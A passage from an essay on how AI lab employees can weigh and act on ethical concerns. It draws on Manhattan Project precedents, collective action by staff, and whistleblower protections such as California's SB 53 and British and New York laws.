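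Robert Wilson raised the question at Los Alamos, but only among colleagues, and the laboratory's director persuaded them to continue. It is better to ask someone outside the group as well, as Rotblat did when he consulted his old professor, Wertenstein. In a 1999 review of experiments, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that people reason more self-critically when they expect to explain themselves to an audience whose views they don't know. A friend who always agrees and a known opponent are therefore both poor choices. An employee can discuss her reasons without revealing trade secrets.

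Some of Rotblat's colleagues stayed because they feared for their careers, and some surveillance engineers stayed because they needed a visa or the pay. Staff can make leaving easier by saving money, avoiding expenses that only a lab salary can cover, selling shares when the rules allow, and keeping in touch with people in other fields. The evidence for this comes from interviews in which financially secure people said it was easier to refuse. Some people leave anyway, as Coxon did before his shares had vested.

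Rotblat left alone, and the project went on without him. Staff who want to change what a company does usually have to act together. Employees who campaigned against Project Maven probably helped keep Google out of weapons work for several years. Two months after the July statement, Amodei used its title for his own essay and proposed that companies slow down together. The statement may have encouraged him, but he gave other reasons. The signers could go further by promising to leave a particular kind of project if a set number of colleagues did the same, so that nobody would have to go first. It is unknown whether people would keep such a promise.

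### Legal protection for those who speak

The Chicago scientists could have gone to prison for describing the bomb to a newspaper. AI staff have more protection, though less than many may suppose. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees for reporting that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also let employees report concerns anonymously and update them each month on the company's response.

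The protection covers reports to the state attorney general, to federal authorities and to people in the company who can investigate, but not posts on X or interviews. It applies only to employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so a pretraining researcher such as Coxon probably would not qualify. An older California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a breach of the law, but most of what lab staff fear does not break the law.

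In Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, the law has protected workers who disclose dangers to health and safety since 1999, and under strict conditions this protection can cover telling the press. From 1 January 2027 New York will require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and from 2028 Illinois will require annual independent audits. Those duties fall on the companies, but an employee who knows that a report was false will be able to report a breach of the law.
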